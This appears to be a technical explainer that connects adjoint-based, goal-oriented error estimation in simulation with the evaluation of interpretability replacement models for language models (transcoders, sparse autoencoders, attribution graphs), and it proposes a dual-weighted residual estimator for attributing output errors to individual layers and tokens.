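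The fine model is a large linear system Au = f, and the output is g·u. The software puts the reduced solution u₀ into the system to get the residual r = f − Au₀, and a reduced adjoint solution z₀ into the adjoint system to get r* = g − Aᵀz₀. The output error then satisfies

|Q(u) − Q(u₀) − z₀·r| ≤ |r*| |r| / σ

where σ is the smallest factor by which A can change a vector's length. The term z₀·r is the theorem's first term. It vanishes if the solution and the adjoint use the same reduced basis, as it does for a grid, but not in general if each has its own.

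In the 2 × 2 system from earlier, the approximate solution (1, 1) and the approximate adjoint (−0.1, 0.3) gave a first term of 0.3, and the true error was 0.4. The residuals have lengths of 1 and 0.224, and σ is 1.38, so the right-hand side is 0.162. The output error must therefore lie between 0.138 and 0.462.

The bound is guaranteed only if the software uses the true σ or a smaller number, and finding such a number for every parameter value can be difficult. The method saves work when the output is needed for many parameter values. If A is a sum of a few fixed matrices with coefficients that depend on the parameters, the software can do all the calculations that scale with the fine model's size in advance. It can then compute each new solution and its residual lengths quickly. For a single parameter value, solving the fine model directly would be quicker.

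### Certified models with separated variables

Proper generalized decomposition (PGD) needs no earlier runs of the fine model. For a plate, it writes the temperature as a sum of products, called modes:

u₀(x, z) = r₁(x)s₁(z) + r₂(x)s₂(z) + …

In this formula, x is the position across the plate and z is the depth, not the adjoint. A grid with 100 × 100 points across the plate and 100 through its thickness has a million unknowns, but each mode on that grid has only 10,100. The software adds one mode at a time, solving alternately for r and s until both converge.

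*Certification of PGD reduced-order models with separated spatial variables* (Ruel, Chamoin and colleagues, 2026) bounds the total error of such a model, including the grid error and the error from using too few modes. The bound requires an equilibrated flux, as bounds on grid error do, but solving small local problems can't provide it here because a PGD solution doesn't satisfy the finite element equations.

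Ruel and colleagues instead start with a simple flow that balances the sources and improve it with a second PGD calculation. Each mode of that calculation is built to add no net heat anywhere, so the balance and the bound hold however many modes the software uses.

In a test on a square, the bound on the energy-norm error was between 1.00 and 5.63 times the true error. The highest ratio came from a fine grid with only one mode each for the temperature and the heat flow. With four modes each, the ratio on that grid fell to 1.28, and using quadratic instead of linear pieces for the heat flow lowered it further to 1.02. Ruel and colleagues recommend at least one more mode for the heat flow than for the temperature.

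Bounding an output error also requires an adjoint solution and a balanced flow for it. The output error provably differs from a computed correction C by at most half the product of the two energy-norm bounds. The factor of one half comes from using the average of the balanced flow and the flow implied by the computed temperature. If C is 0.02 and half the product is 0.01, the output error lies between 0.01 and 0.03, so the certified bound is 0.03.

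The method was tested on a square whose outer quarters conduct heat ten times as well as its middle half. The output was an average slope that determines the material's effective conductivity. The software added modes until the error bound stopped falling, then refined the grid and started again. The bound was 1.74 times the true error after the first round and 1.38 times at the end, when the model had four modes and met a tolerance of 1%.

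This output needed no adjoint solve because its adjoint was the solution divided by the area. In general, a certified output takes four PGD calculations, two for the solution and its balanced flow and two for the adjoint. The proof covers only linear diffusion and assumes that errors from numerical integration and the linear solvers are negligible.

### Surrogates fitted to examples

Engineers build some surrogates by fitting them to results from the fine model, without simplified equations. Prudhomme and Bryant (2015), in *Adaptive Surrogate Modeling for Response Surface Approximations with Application to Bayesian Inference*, fit polynomials to runs of a turbulence model whose parameters are uncertain. For any new parameter values, the polynomials predict the velocity at every point across a channel, and the output is an average of that velocity.

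The surrogate predicts the whole velocity profile, not just the average velocity, so the software can put the prediction into the turbulence equations and compute a residual. Prudhomme and Bryant solve the adjoint of the fine equations, linearised at the polynomial surrogate's prediction, and use the estimated output error to decide which polynomial terms to add. They measure this error over the whole range of parameters, so a surrogate that is accurate at the fitted points but poor between them gets a large estimate. The estimate leaves out the nonlinear remainder.

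A neural operator is a network trained to imitate an equation solver. For example, it might take a map of a material's conductivity and return the temperature everywhere. Its training examples usually come from the fine model. Its average error on test examples doesn't determine its error for a new material, but the residual can be computed for each new input without knowing the correct answer.

The linear problem for ê can correct a neural operator's prediction u₀ because it doesn't depend on how u₀ was obtained. The corrected prediction is u₀ + ê. If u₀ is already close to the solution, this step roughly squares the error. In the earlier equation u² = 1, one step improved 0.8 to 1.025. If u₀ is poor, the step may make it worse. In the same equation, a prediction of 0.1 becomes 5.05, so the error grows from 0.9 to about 4.

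The size of the residual alone is a poor test of a network's prediction. Suppose a network predicts the rod's exact temperature plus ripples that are 0.001 high and repeat every 0.01 along the rod. The ripples hardly affect the average temperature, but their slopes reach 0.63, compared with at most 0.5 for the true profile, so the residual is large. Weighting the residual by the smooth adjoint for the average temperature gives a very small number, because the positive and negative contributions of the ripples almost cancel.

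Computing the residual takes one evaluation of the fine equations, but computing ê takes a linear solve of the fine model's size. If a nonlinear fine model normally needs ten such solves, the correction saves about nine per input, not counting the training runs. The correction saves nothing for a linear model, because solving for ê takes as much work as solving the fine model.

An engineer who needs only one output can reduce the work by computing an adjoint solution for one input and reusing it for similar inputs. Each new estimate then takes only a residual evaluation and a weighted sum. The weights become less accurate for inputs further from the original, so the engineer still has to solve the fine model for some inputs to check the estimates.

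## What reconstruction error reveals about a language model's output

Researchers score a replacement model by running it and the original network on the same text. Some scores measure how much the replacement's activations differ from the original network's, and others measure how much its predictions differ. A replacement can do well on one kind of score and badly on the other.

### Scores inside the network and at its output

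The mean squared error is the usual measure of reconstruction error. Its size depends on how large the activations in a particular network happen to be, so researchers often report the fraction of variance explained instead. O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025), in *Resurrecting the Salmon*, define it as

1 − Var(x − x̂) / Var(x)

Here x is the original activation vector, x̂ is its approximation, and Var is the sum of the variances of the components. A perfect approximation scores 1, and one that always returns the average activation scores 0. An approximation that is wrong by the same amount on every input also scores 1, because a constant error has no variance. Such an error could shift every output, and it would show up in the mean squared error.

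To measure the effect on predictions, researchers put the approximation in place of the original activations and run the rest of the network. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that actually came next. Loss recovered compares the loss with the approximation to the original loss and to the loss after setting the activations to zero:

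1 − (loss with approximation − original loss) / (loss with zeros − original loss)

If these three losses are 3.2, 3.0 and 7.0, the approximation recovers 95% of the loss. Some researchers use average activations instead of zeros. If this baseline gave a loss of 4.0 instead of 7.0, the same approximation would recover only 80%. Shi, Li and colleagues (2026) warn in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* that scores with these two baselines are not comparable.

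The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence compares the probabilities of all possible next tokens. If the original network gives token i the probability pᵢ and the replacement gives it qᵢ, then

KL = Σᵢ pᵢ ln(pᵢ / qᵢ)

This is zero only when the two sets of probabilities are identical. Top-token agreement, a simpler measure, is the share of cases in which both networks give the highest probability to the same token.

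These output scores can disagree too. Suppose the original model gives "tea", "coffee" and "milk" probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.1, and the replacement gives them 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4. If the next word is "tea", the loss and the top token are unchanged, but the KL divergence is 0.42. If the probabilities of two tokens instead change from 0.51 and 0.49 to 0.49 and 0.51, the top token changes, but the KL divergence is only 0.0008.

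| Score | What it compares | Where |
|---|---|---|
| Mean squared error | Activations and their approximations | Inside the network |
| Variance explained | The same, relative to how much the activations vary | Inside the network |
| Loss recovered | The probability of the actual next token | At the output |
| KL divergence | The probabilities of all next tokens | At the output |
| Top-token agreement | The most likely next token | At the output |

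Researchers average all five over a sample of text.

### Cross-layer transcoders

Most language models alternate between two kinds of layer. Attention layers bring in information from earlier positions in the text, and multilayer perceptrons (MLPs) process each position separately. Both add their outputs to a running total called the residual stream, which later layers read. In *Circuit Tracing* (2025), Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic built a replacement model that keeps the original attention layers and replaces every MLP.

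They used a cross-layer transcoder. Each of its features reads the residual stream at one layer and contributes to the MLP outputs of that layer and all later ones. If aₖ is the list of feature activations at layer k, the approximate MLP output at layer m is

ŷₘ = W₁ₘa₁ + W₂ₘa₂ + … + Wₘₘaₘ

where each W is a matrix that the transcoder learns. Training minimises the squared error in the MLP outputs, summed over the layers, plus a penalty on active features. This objective doesn't include the network's predictions.

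The largest transcoder for an 18-layer research model had 10 million features, about 88 of them active at each token, and a normalised reconstruction error of about 11.5%. A transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model, had 30 million features, about 235 of them active at a time, and an error of 21.7%.

When the transcoder replaced all the MLPs in the 18-layer model, the top token matched the original model's on only half of the test prompts. The test was harder than ordinary text because it used only tokens that the original model predicted correctly with less than 80% confidence. Even so, it would be hard to guess from an 11.5% error in the activations that half of these predictions would change. One reason is that the transcoder was trained on the original model's activations, but in the full replacement model it receives activations already altered by its earlier errors, so the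 errors can compound.

### Why error terms restore the output without explaining it

To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues build a more exact version called a local replacement model. They run the original network on the prompt, then hold the attention patterns and the normalisation scaling factors fixed at their values from that run. The attention patterns determine how much each position takes from the others. At every layer and position, they also add the layer defect, which is the original MLP's output minus the transcoder's output, both computed from the original activations. With these corrections, the local model reproduces every activation and logit exactly.

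The correction guarantees an exact match however poor the transcoder is. If an MLP outputs 9 and the transcoder outputs 6, the correction is 3. If the transcoder had learned nothing and output 0, the correction would be 9 and the final answer would still match the original model's.

The match also holds only for the prompt that supplied the corrections. Suppose an MLP squares its input and the transcoder doubles it. For an input of 3, the MLP gives 9 and the transcoder gives 6, so the correction is 3. For an input of 4, the MLP gives 16, but the transcoder with the same correction gives 8 + 3 = 11. Ameisen and colleagues compare the local model to a Taylor approximation, which is also accurate near one point and less accurate further away. But a first-order Taylor approximation has the right slope at that point, while the correction guarantees only the right value. In this example, the MLP's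 slope at 3 is 6, but the corrected transcoder's slope is 2.

An attribution graph represents the local model. Its nodes are the tokens of the prompt, the active features, the corrections (called error nodes) and the output logits. The weight of an edge from one feature to another is the first feature's activation multiplied by its linear effect on the second. Error nodes have outgoing edges but no incoming ones, so the graph shows how a layer defect affected the output, much as an adjoint solution weights a residual, but not what in the prompt produced the defect.

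This can hide exactly the computation a safety researcher wants to see. In one example, a user asks Claude 3.5 Haiku to write malware but scrambles the letters of the request, and the model refuses. The local model reproduces the refusal perfectly, but almost all the nodes on the scrambled words are error nodes, so researchers can't use the graph to trace the refusal back to the words that caused it.

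### Replacement and completeness scores

Ameisen and colleagues use two scores to measure how much of a graph depends on error nodes. Both start by taking the absolute value of every edge and rescaling each node's inputs to add up to 1.

Suppose an output gets 80% of its input from one feature and 20% from an error node. The feature gets half of its input from the prompt and half from another error node. The replacement score is the total strength of the paths from the prompt to the output that avoid error nodes, which here is 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4. The completeness score is based on each important node's direct inputs, so it counts the feature's 80% contribution to the output even though half of the feature's own input comes from an error node.

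For the prompt "Examiner interviews are available via", which the model completes with "telephone", the cross-layer transcoder had a replacement score of 0.61 and a completeness score of 0.80. With a separate transcoder for each layer and the same total number of features, the scores were 0.37 and 0.78. Shi and colleagues report these scores for the model as a whole, but Ameisen and colleagues list them beside the graphs for this prompt, so they may not be averages. Shi and colleagues suggest that the replacement score improves more than the completeness score because cross-layer features shorten the paths, leaving fewer chances to pass through an error node.

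The graph's scores ignore signs, so two error nodes with opposite effects both lower the scores even if they cancel. A replacement score of 0.61 therefore doesn't mean that the logit is wrong by 39%. The scores also don't account for how the attention patterns arose. On a multiple-choice question about the end of the Second World War, the graph showed that the model chose B because of a feature on the token after "(B)", but not how the model recognised 1945 as the correct answer.

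### Testing the graphs with interventions

The local model's exact output can't show whether it works like the original, so Ameisen and colleagues change features inside the original network and check whether the effects match the graph. For the sum 36 + 59, they reversed the sign of the features for a first number ending in 6. Claude 3.5 Haiku then answered 98 instead of 95, as if it had added 9 and 9 in the last digit but kept the same tens digit. When they reversed the features for a second number ending in 9, the model answered 91, although the same reasoning would predict 92.

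In broader tests on the 18-layer model, they switched off each feature in turn on 20 prompts and measured the effect on later features. These effects had a rank correlation of 0.72 with the influence shown in the graph. They also made the same change in the local model and in the original. One layer later, the two responses had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, where 1 means the same direction, but the normalised squared difference was already about 0.4. The differences grew considerably over further layers.

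Larger transcoders had lower reconstruction error, but they responded to these changes slightly less faithfully in direction and much less faithfully in size. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the fixed normalisation factors are partly responsible for the errors in size. Ranking these transcoders by reconstruction error alone would give the wrong order for this test.

The intervention tests are also easier to pass than they look. With attention patterns fixed, the direct effect of one feature on the next is almost certain to match the graph's prediction, because the intervention and the graph use the same linear weights. Only the indirect effects that follow test the graph. In the case studies, the researchers usually changed several features at once and chose the range of layers that gave the largest effect.

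### Errors of equal size with different effects

In an early test on GPT-2 small, a language model from 2019, a researcher replaced activations with a sparse autoencoder's reconstructions, and then with random vectors at the same distance from the original activations. Over two million tokens, the KL divergence from the model's original output was 2.2 to 4.5 times as large with the reconstructions as with the random vectors for residual stream activations. For attention outputs, the ratio was only 0.9 to 1.7. Correcting the length of the reconstructions didn't help, so the direction of the error was responsible.

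The comparison with random errors is evidence of a fault in autoencoders only if random errors are a fair baseline. If a network uses only 500 of its 1,000 activation dimensions, about half of a random error's squared length lies in dimensions that have no effect. An autoencoder's error is more likely to lie in the dimensions the network uses.

Later work on the same model supports this explanation. In *Features that Make a Difference*, Olmo, Wilson and colleagues (2024) measured how quickly the loss changes when an activation moves towards another real activation. From the fourth layer on, the loss changed faster in these directions than in random ones, even after they adjusted the random directions to match how activations usually vary. The original ratio of 2.2 to 4.5 therefore reflects how harmless random errors are as much as how harmful the autoencoder's errors are, but it still shows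 that the length of an error doesn't determine its effect on the output.

Olmo and colleagues also added random errors of various lengths and found only a weak correlation between an error's length and the resulting change in loss. For errors of the same length, the effect varied by up to a factor of 1,000 depending on direction. The gradient of the loss predicted the effect much better than length did, especially for small errors in later layers.

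### Training a dictionary on its effects

An autoencoder can be trained directly on the output that matters. Apollo Research's end-to-end autoencoders minimise the KL divergence between the network's original predictions and its predictions when the autoencoder's reconstruction replaces its activations. Shi and colleagues report that, with the same number of active features, the increase in loss from these autoencoders was less than 45% of the increase from ordinary ones.

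The two types of autoencoder also allocated their features differently. At one layer, the direction in which the activations varied most had almost no effect on the output after the first token. An ordinary autoencoder used 593 features for a cluster around this direction, while a version trained on both the output and the activations of later layers used two.

Training on the KL divergence alone had a different problem. Autoencoders with different random starting values learned different features, and the later layers reached similar predictions through different activations. The output can therefore be accurate even when the computation behind it differs from the original model's, which defeats the purpose of a model meant to help people understand that computation. Adding the errors in later activations to the training objective was meant to prevent this.

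Olmo and colleagues tried a smaller change, the gradient sparse autoencoder or g-SAE. It still minimises reconstruction error, but it chooses its active features partly by their effect. An ordinary TopK autoencoder keeps the k features with the largest activations zᵢ. The g-SAE keeps those with the largest values of

zᵢ(1 + β|gᵢ|)

where gᵢ is how quickly the loss changes along feature i's direction and β controls how much this matters. A weakly active feature can therefore replace a stronger one if the output is more sensitive to it.

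On GPT-2 small, the g-SAE had about the same reconstruction error as the TopK autoencoder but increased the language model's loss slightly less. With 32 active features, 34% of the g-SAE's features were inactive throughout five consecutive batches of text, compared with 43% of the TopK autoencoder's. Adding a g-SAE feature's direction to the activations also raised the probability of the tokens associated with that feature, on average, over five times as much as adding a TopK feature's direction did.

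The small improvement in loss is hard to interpret. The gradient depends on the actual next token, so the formula gives the autoencoder information that the language model doesn't have when it makes its prediction. Some of the improvement could come from that information.

### What an autoencoder leaves out

A 2025 study by Engels and colleagues, summarised by Shi and colleagues, examined the part of each activation that autoencoders fail to reconstruct. They fitted a linear formula to predict this error from the original activation. The formula explained 15% to 72% of the variance in an average component of the error, depending on the autoencoder, and 70% to 95% of the variance in the error's squared length. The errors are therefore far from random noise. Larger autoencoders also tend to reconstruct activations poorly in the same contexts as smaller ones.

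For one layer of Gemma 2 9B, an open Google model, researchers fitted the unexplained fraction as 0.186 + 2.708/d^0.317, where d is the number of features in the dictionary. This gives 31% for 16,384 features and 22% for a million. If the formula holds far beyond the sizes they tested, even an infinitely large dictionary would leave 18.6% unexplained.

The same study also gives some support for using average error as a measure. When Engels and colleagues put the predictable and unpredictable parts of the error into the network separately, each raised the loss in proportion to its length. So an error's length can be a reasonable guide to the average loss for errors of one kind, though a poor one for a particular error in a particular direction.

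The average error also depends on the text used to measure it. O'Neill and colleagues trained autoencoders only on medical questions and answers and compared them with public autoencoders of similar size trained on general text. On medical text, the specialised ones explained about 15% to 20% more of the variance and left less error that could be predicted linearly. A researcher studying medical advice would learn little about this gap from a score averaged over general web text.

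In a 2026 experiment described by Shi and colleagues, a small part of the variance in a language model's activations had most of the effect on its output. Gurnee and colleagues measured how activations affect the probability of each token, averaged over many contexts, and used the resulting directions to split the activation for a concept into two parts. The part built from these directions held a median of only 6% to 7% of the variance. Swapping it for the corresponding part of another concept's activation put that other concept among the model's top five answers in 59% of trials, compared with 5% for swapping the much larger remainder. Shi and colleagues note that the experiment used proprietary models and that they found no replication of it.

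### Reconstruction against replacement

*Comparing Sparsified MLPs and Transcoders* (Shabalin and Piotrowski, October 2026) gives the most direct comparison of the two kinds of score. It tests whether transcoders do better than simply keeping the most active neurons in each MLP, where a neuron is one of the MLP's own internal activations. The simpler method keeps the top 50 or so neurons at each token and sets the rest to zero.

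On Gemma 3 4B, this did badly on both scores. The unexplained variance was above 1, so always returning the average output would have been more accurate. Ameisen and colleagues had also found that neurons did worse than transcoders. Shabalin and Piotrowski then trained one linear correction for each layer, a matrix that multiplies the pruned output. This brought the KL divergence below that of the transcoders, although the transcoders still explained much more of the variance. More elaborate corrections reduced the unexplained variance further but didn't improve the KL divergence. The pattern was similar in other models.

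The transcoder does better than the neurons on variance explained but worse on KL divergence, which is strong evidence that the two scores measure different things. It doesn't show that neurons are the better starting point, because the researchers trained the neurons' corrections partly to reduce KL divergence, whereas transcoders normally learn from reconstruction error alone. A fairer comparison would give the transcoders a correction trained in the same way.

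Shabalin and Piotrowski's results suggest that some of what transcoders capture is irrelevant to the model's average behaviour, a narrower conclusion than their own, which is that it is irrelevant to the model's behaviour in general. They looked for features that detect particular two-word phrases, and the best transcoder feature fired on the right phrase in 75.6% of cases, against almost none for neurons. Each phrase is rare, so a feature that detects it could strongly affect the model's output when the phrase appears and still have almost no effect on the average KL divergence.

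They also compared slopes, which error terms don't correct. For a layer with many inputs and outputs, the slopes form a matrix called the Jacobian. In one layer of Gemma 3 4B, the cosine similarity between the transcoder's Jacobian and the original MLP's was only about 0.3. Nearly all of that similarity came from features that closely copied single neurons, and the other features together reached about 0.05. Accurate outputs on a sample of text are therefore weak evidence that a transcoder responds to small input changes as the original layer does.

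### The case for average measures

Average reconstruction error is still useful. It takes little computation, because a researcher can store a layer's activations once and train many autoencoders on them without running the rest of the network each time. It is also precise, and an audit that Shi and colleagues describe found that reconstruction scores best distinguished autoencoders from one another, although they don't show whether the features are the right ones.

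A stronger argument for reconstruction error is that it is not tied to one output. If a replacement reproduced every activation exactly, every output would be right, including those nobody had thought to check. A score for one chosen output can't guarantee that. Ameisen and colleagues train their transcoder to match each layer, and not just the final predictions, partly because they hope this makes it more likely to use the same mechanisms as the original. Similar predictions don't guarantee the same mechanisms, since the end-to-end autoencoders reached similar predictions by different routes.

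The KL divergence is similarly general. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability of any set of next tokens changes by at most √(KL/2), even if the set wasn't chosen in advance. For example, if the KL divergence on a prompt is 0.02, the total probability of all the words that could begin a refusal changes by at most 0.1.

The KL divergence is an average over tokens, weighted by their probabilities in the original model, and researchers then average it over many prompts. Suppose a replacement model raises the probability of a dangerous token from 0.0001 to 0.01. The token is now a hundred times as likely, but the KL divergence on that prompt can be as low as 0.0095. If this happens on one prompt in a thousand and the other predictions are perfect, the average is about 0.00001. Another replacement with a slightly worse average could easily give this token the right probability.

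## How to build an adjoint estimator for a replacement model

A researcher who cares about the probability of one dangerous token can make that probability the quantity of interest and ask which parts of the replacement model cause the error in it. The dual-weighted residual method is a way to locate the sources of such an error in simulations. It also applies to networks because a network is a system of equations too, with one equation for each layer.

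The estimator below combines known parts, but it is not an established method with published tests on language models. An equivalent estimator may exist under another name. The closest interpretability method is in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (2026), which multiplies a transcoder's error by a gradient to get the error's direct effect on a later feature or logit. *Layerwise goal-oriented adaptivity for neural ODEs* (Hintermüller, Hinze and Korolev, 2026) and *An optimal control approach for neural network architecture adaptation* (Krishnanunni, Scott and Bui-Thanh, 2026) use the dual-weighted residual method to decide where a network needs more layers. Their reference is an ideal network of infinite depth, whereas a replacement model is compared with an existing network.

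### Layer defects and their weights

Write the original network as xₗ₊₁ = Fₗ(xₗ), where x₀ is the input, xₗ is the list of activations after l layers and xₙ is the final output. The replacement is x̂ₗ₊₁ = Gₗ(x̂ₗ), starting from the same input. The layer defect is

rₗ₊₁ = Fₗ(x̂ₗ) − Gₗ(x̂ₗ)

The defect is the residual from substituting the replacement's activations into the original network's equations. The original layer and its replacement receive the same input x̂ₗ, so the defect contains only the error introduced at that layer.

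The total error after l layers is eₗ = xₗ − x̂ₗ. Adding and subtracting Fₗ(x̂ₗ) splits the next error into an inherited part and a new part:

eₗ₊₁ = [Fₗ(xₗ) − Fₗ(x̂ₗ)] + rₗ₊₁ ≈ Jₗeₗ + rₗ₊₁

Jₗ is the Jacobian (the matrix of partial derivatives) of the original layer at x̂ₗ. The approximation treats the layer as linear between x̂ₗ and xₗ.

The adjoint vectors λₗ start at the output, where λₙ is the gradient of Q at x̂ₙ, and follow the rule λₗ = Jₗᵀλₗ₊₁. Multiplying the error equation by λₗ₊₁ gives

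λₗ₊₁·eₗ₊₁ ≈ λₗ·eₗ + λₗ₊₁·rₗ₊₁

The input error e₀ is zero, so adding up these equations over all the layers leaves

Q(xₙ) − Q(x̂ₙ) ≈ λ₁·r₁ + λ₂·r₂ + … + λₙ·rₙ

The rule for λₗ is backpropagation, which solves the transposed equations from the last layer to the first, the same order used to compute the weights for the pollutant tank. The gradients that training software computes are therefore adjoint solutions.

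These gradients must come from the original layers, evaluated at the replacement's activations. In simulations, engineers usually have to approximate the adjoint, but for a replacement model, one backward pass through the original layers computes it to within rounding error.

### A two-layer example

Suppose the original network doubles its input and then squares the result, so F₀ = 2x and F₁ = x². The replacement uses G₀ = 1.9x and G₁ = x² + 0.1, and Q is the final value. For an input of 1, the original gives 2 and then 4, and the replacement gives 1.9 and then 3.71. The error in Q is 0.29.

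The first defect is 2 − 1.9 = 0.1 and the second is 3.61 − 3.71 = −0.1. The second defect is already at the output, so its weight is 1. The weight of the first is the slope of x² at 1.9, which is 3.8. The contributions are 0.38 and −0.1, which sum to an estimate of 0.28.

The two defects are the same size, so a squared error would score the layers equally. But the first defect has almost four times as much effect on the output as the second, and the second's effect partly cancels the first's. Repairing only the second layer would therefore increase the output error from 0.29 to 0.39.

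### The exact sum

The estimate misses 0.01 because the slope of x² rises from 3.8 to 4 between 1.9 and 2. An exact version avoids slopes altogether. Let Hₗ be the output of a hybrid network that uses the replacement for the first l layers and the original for the rest. H₀ is then the original's output and Hₙ is the replacement's, so

Q(xₙ) − Q(x̂ₙ) = (H₀ − H₁) + (H₁ − H₂) + … + (Hₙ₋₁ − Hₙ)

Every hybrid except the first and last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so it cancels. Two neighbouring hybrids differ in a single layer, where one uses the original and the other uses the replacement. Both use the original network for all later layers. The difference between their outputs is the full effect of that layer's defect, however nonlinear the later layers are.

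In the example, the three hybrids give 4, 3.61 and 3.71. The contributions are 0.39 and −0.10, and they add up to exactly 0.29.

Averaging the gradients at both ends of the first defect gives the same result. The gradients are 3.8 at 1.9 and 4 at 2, and multiplying their average, 3.9, by the defect of 0.1 gives 0.39. This is the trapezoidal rule again, and it is exact here because the remaining layer is quadratic.

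In a deep network, finding the gradient at the far end of every defect would take a separate forward and backward pass for each layer, more work than computing the exact contribution. Averaging two complete sets of gradients takes less computation. One set is evaluated at the replacement's activations, and the other comes from an ordinary backward pass through the original on its own activations. With these gradients, the adjoint residual in the modelling-error theorem is zero, and the theorem reduces to the defects weighted by the average gradients, plus a remainder that is cubic in the errors. Engineers can't normally do this because it requires the fine solution.

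We can see the difference by adding a third layer that squares its input again and keeping it unchanged in the replacement. The outputs are then 16 and 13.764.

| Method | First defect | Second defect | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradients at the replacement's activations | 2.820 | −0.742 | 2.078 |
| Gradients at the original's activations | 3.200 | −0.800 | 2.400 |
| Average of the two | 3.010 | −0.771 | 2.239 |
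| Exact sum | 2.968 | −0.732 | 2.236 |

Averaging reduces the error in the total from about 0.16 to 0.003. But the separate contributions are each off by about 0.04, in opposite directions, so an accurate total doesn't prove that the contributions are right.

### The mirror form and error nodes

The hybrids can also use the original for the first l layers and the replacement for the rest. The defects are then Fₗ(xₗ) − Gₗ(xₗ), measured on the original's activations, and each one passes through the remaining replacement layers. The sum of the resulting output changes is also exact. Its linear version needs one backward pass through the replacement layers, evaluated at the original's activations. In the first two-layer example, it gives 0.40 − 0.10 = 0.30.

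Ameisen and colleagues use the same defects as error nodes, and transcoder training reduces them. But a layer with no error on the original model's activations can still add error when the whole replacement runs.

Suppose instead that the second replacement layer in the two-layer example doubles its input, so G₁ = 2x. The replacement now outputs 3.8, and the error is 0.2.

| Defects measured on | Then passed through | First layer | Second layer | Total |
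|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement's activations | Original | 0.39 | −0.19 | 0.20 |
| Original's activations | Replacement | 0.20 | 0 | 0.20 |
| Replacement's activations | Replacement | 0.20 | −0.19 | 0.01 |

At the original model's activation of 2, doubling and squaring both give 4, so the second layer's error node is zero and an attribution graph would show no fault there, but at the replacement's activation of 1.9 they differ by 0.19. The first two rows both add up to the true error but divide it differently between the layers, so there is no unique way to assign a share of an output error to one layer.

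The last row gives the effect of repairing each layer while leaving the other simplified. Repairing the first layer raises the output from 3.8 to the correct value, 4, while repairing the second lowers it to 3.61. These effects don't add up to the true error, but this is the right calculation for a researcher who has time to improve only one layer. Its linear version multiplies the defects on the replacement's activations by gradients through the replacement.

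Attribution graphs contain something close to the mirror estimate. The backward pass that builds them stops at every MLP, attention pattern and normalisation factor, so an edge from an error node covers only the node's direct effect, and its effects through later features appear as longer paths. The signed sum of all paths from an error node to a logit gives the mirror estimate for a model with fixed attention patterns and normalisation factors, as long as the same features stay active.

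The replacement score for these graphs doesn't measure the output error either. Despite its name, Shabalin and Piotrowski classify it as a measure of reconstruction at each layer, because it doesn't test how well the whole replacement matches the original. The output error here results from removing every correction at once, and that removal can be a large change. Shi and colleagues report that removing error nodes from the residual stream severely disrupts a model.

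### Residual connections, attention and many tokens

If the replacement model only swaps an MLP for a transcoder T, the other components are the same in both models and cancel in the defect. The defect is then MLP(ĥ) − T(ĥ), where ĥ is the residual stream at the MLP's input position when the replacement model runs.

Because the MLP adds its output to the residual stream, the backward pass has an extra term. If λ is the adjoint after the MLP and J is the MLP's Jacobian, the adjoint before it is λ + Jᵀλ. The first term accounts for a defect's direct effect on the output through the residual stream, even if the defect doesn't change any later layer's output.

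With many tokens, each layer has a defect vector and an adjoint vector for every token, and the estimate adds up their products over all layers and tokens. In a left-to-right language model, a defect at a later token can't affect an output at an earlier one, so the adjoint at the later token is zero.

An attention layer that is the same in both models has no defect of its own, but it can carry an error from one token to another, and an error can also change how much attention each token receives. Suppose the last token attends equally to two earlier tokens with values 10 and 0, so the result is 5. If a defect raises the first token's attention score by 0.4 relative to the second, the first token's share rises from 50% to 59.9% and the result rises to 5.99. A full gradient predicts 6, while a gradient with fixed attention patterns predicts no change. An estimator for the complete replacement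 model therefore has to include the slopes of the attention patterns, as well as those of the normalisation factors.

In a cross-layer transcoder, the approximate MLP output depends on features from several earlier layers, so Gₗ isn't a function of x̂ₗ alone. The estimate that uses gradients through the original model still works because it needs only the activations that the replacement produced. Oden and Prudhomme note that their theorem likewise doesn't require the approximate solutions to solve the simplified model's equations. But one faulty feature can create defects in several layers, so the layer that contributes most to the estimate may not contain the feature that caused the defect.

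A researcher can't divide a defect uniquely among a transcoder's features, because the original layer has no features to compare them with. But the researcher can calculate the effect of removing one feature. If the feature has activation a and adds the vector a·d to the layer's output, removing it changes that layer's contribution by a(λ·d). For example, if a layer contributes −0.3 and one of its features has a(λ·d) = 0.3, removing that feature would bring the contribution to zero. The researcher could then check whether the feature should have been active on this prompt.

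### Steps and computing time

For a single prompt, the procedure is:

1. Choose a number Q that changes smoothly with the activations, such as the difference between two logits.
2. Run the replacement and store its activations.
3. Apply each original layer to the stored activations and subtract the replacement layer's output to get the defects.
4. Run a backward pass from Q through the original layers, at the stored activations, to get the adjoint vectors.
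5. Multiply each defect by its adjoint vector, keep the separate products and add them up.
6. Run the original normally and compare the estimate with the measured difference between the outputs.

Standard software can combine the third and fourth steps by running the original layers and subtracting each defect as a constant after its layer. The network then produces the replacement's activations but keeps the original's slopes. The local replacement model does the opposite, adding constants to the transcoders so that they produce the original's activations.

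The procedure takes one run of the replacement, two of the original and one backward pass. The exact sum is also practical if the researcher only wants a contribution for each layer. For an 18-layer network, the hybrids need 171 evaluations of original layers, or 9.5 full runs, so there is little reason to estimate the 18 contributions with gradients.

The backward pass saves more computation when the error is divided by token as well as by layer. In the same network, a 200-token prompt has 3,600 pairs of layers and tokens. Passing each pair's defect separately through the rest of the original model would take about 1,700 full runs, while the backward pass weights all the defects at once. Separate runs also leave out interactions between tokens in the same layer, so their results might not add up to the exact total.

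### Why not measure the output error directly?

Running both networks on the prompt and subtracting their outputs gives the exact output error in two forward passes. The adjoint estimator takes more computation and only approximates this error, so it isn't useful for measuring the total error on a prompt.

The estimator is useful for dividing a known output error among thousands of possible causes. Suppose a replacement model lowers the logit for refusing a request by 2. Subtracting one model's logit from the other's gives this total, but doesn't show whether it came from one token in an early layer or from small errors throughout the network. The researcher can use the products λ·r to choose a few layers and tokens to test directly.

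The researcher can also use the measured total to calculate the effectivity index on every prompt. In the first example it is 0.28/0.29, or about 0.97. An index far from 1 shows that the gradients do not capture something important. An index close to 1 is weaker evidence, because errors in the contributions can cancel, as they did in the three-layer example. The researcher should therefore run the largest defects separately through the network before concluding anything about any one of them.

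These checks have to be repeated for each model. *WriteSAE* (2026) used a formula to predict how features in a recurrent language model change its logits. The predictions explained 98% of the variance in the measured changes at one place in one model. In two other models, they were less accurate than always predicting the average change.

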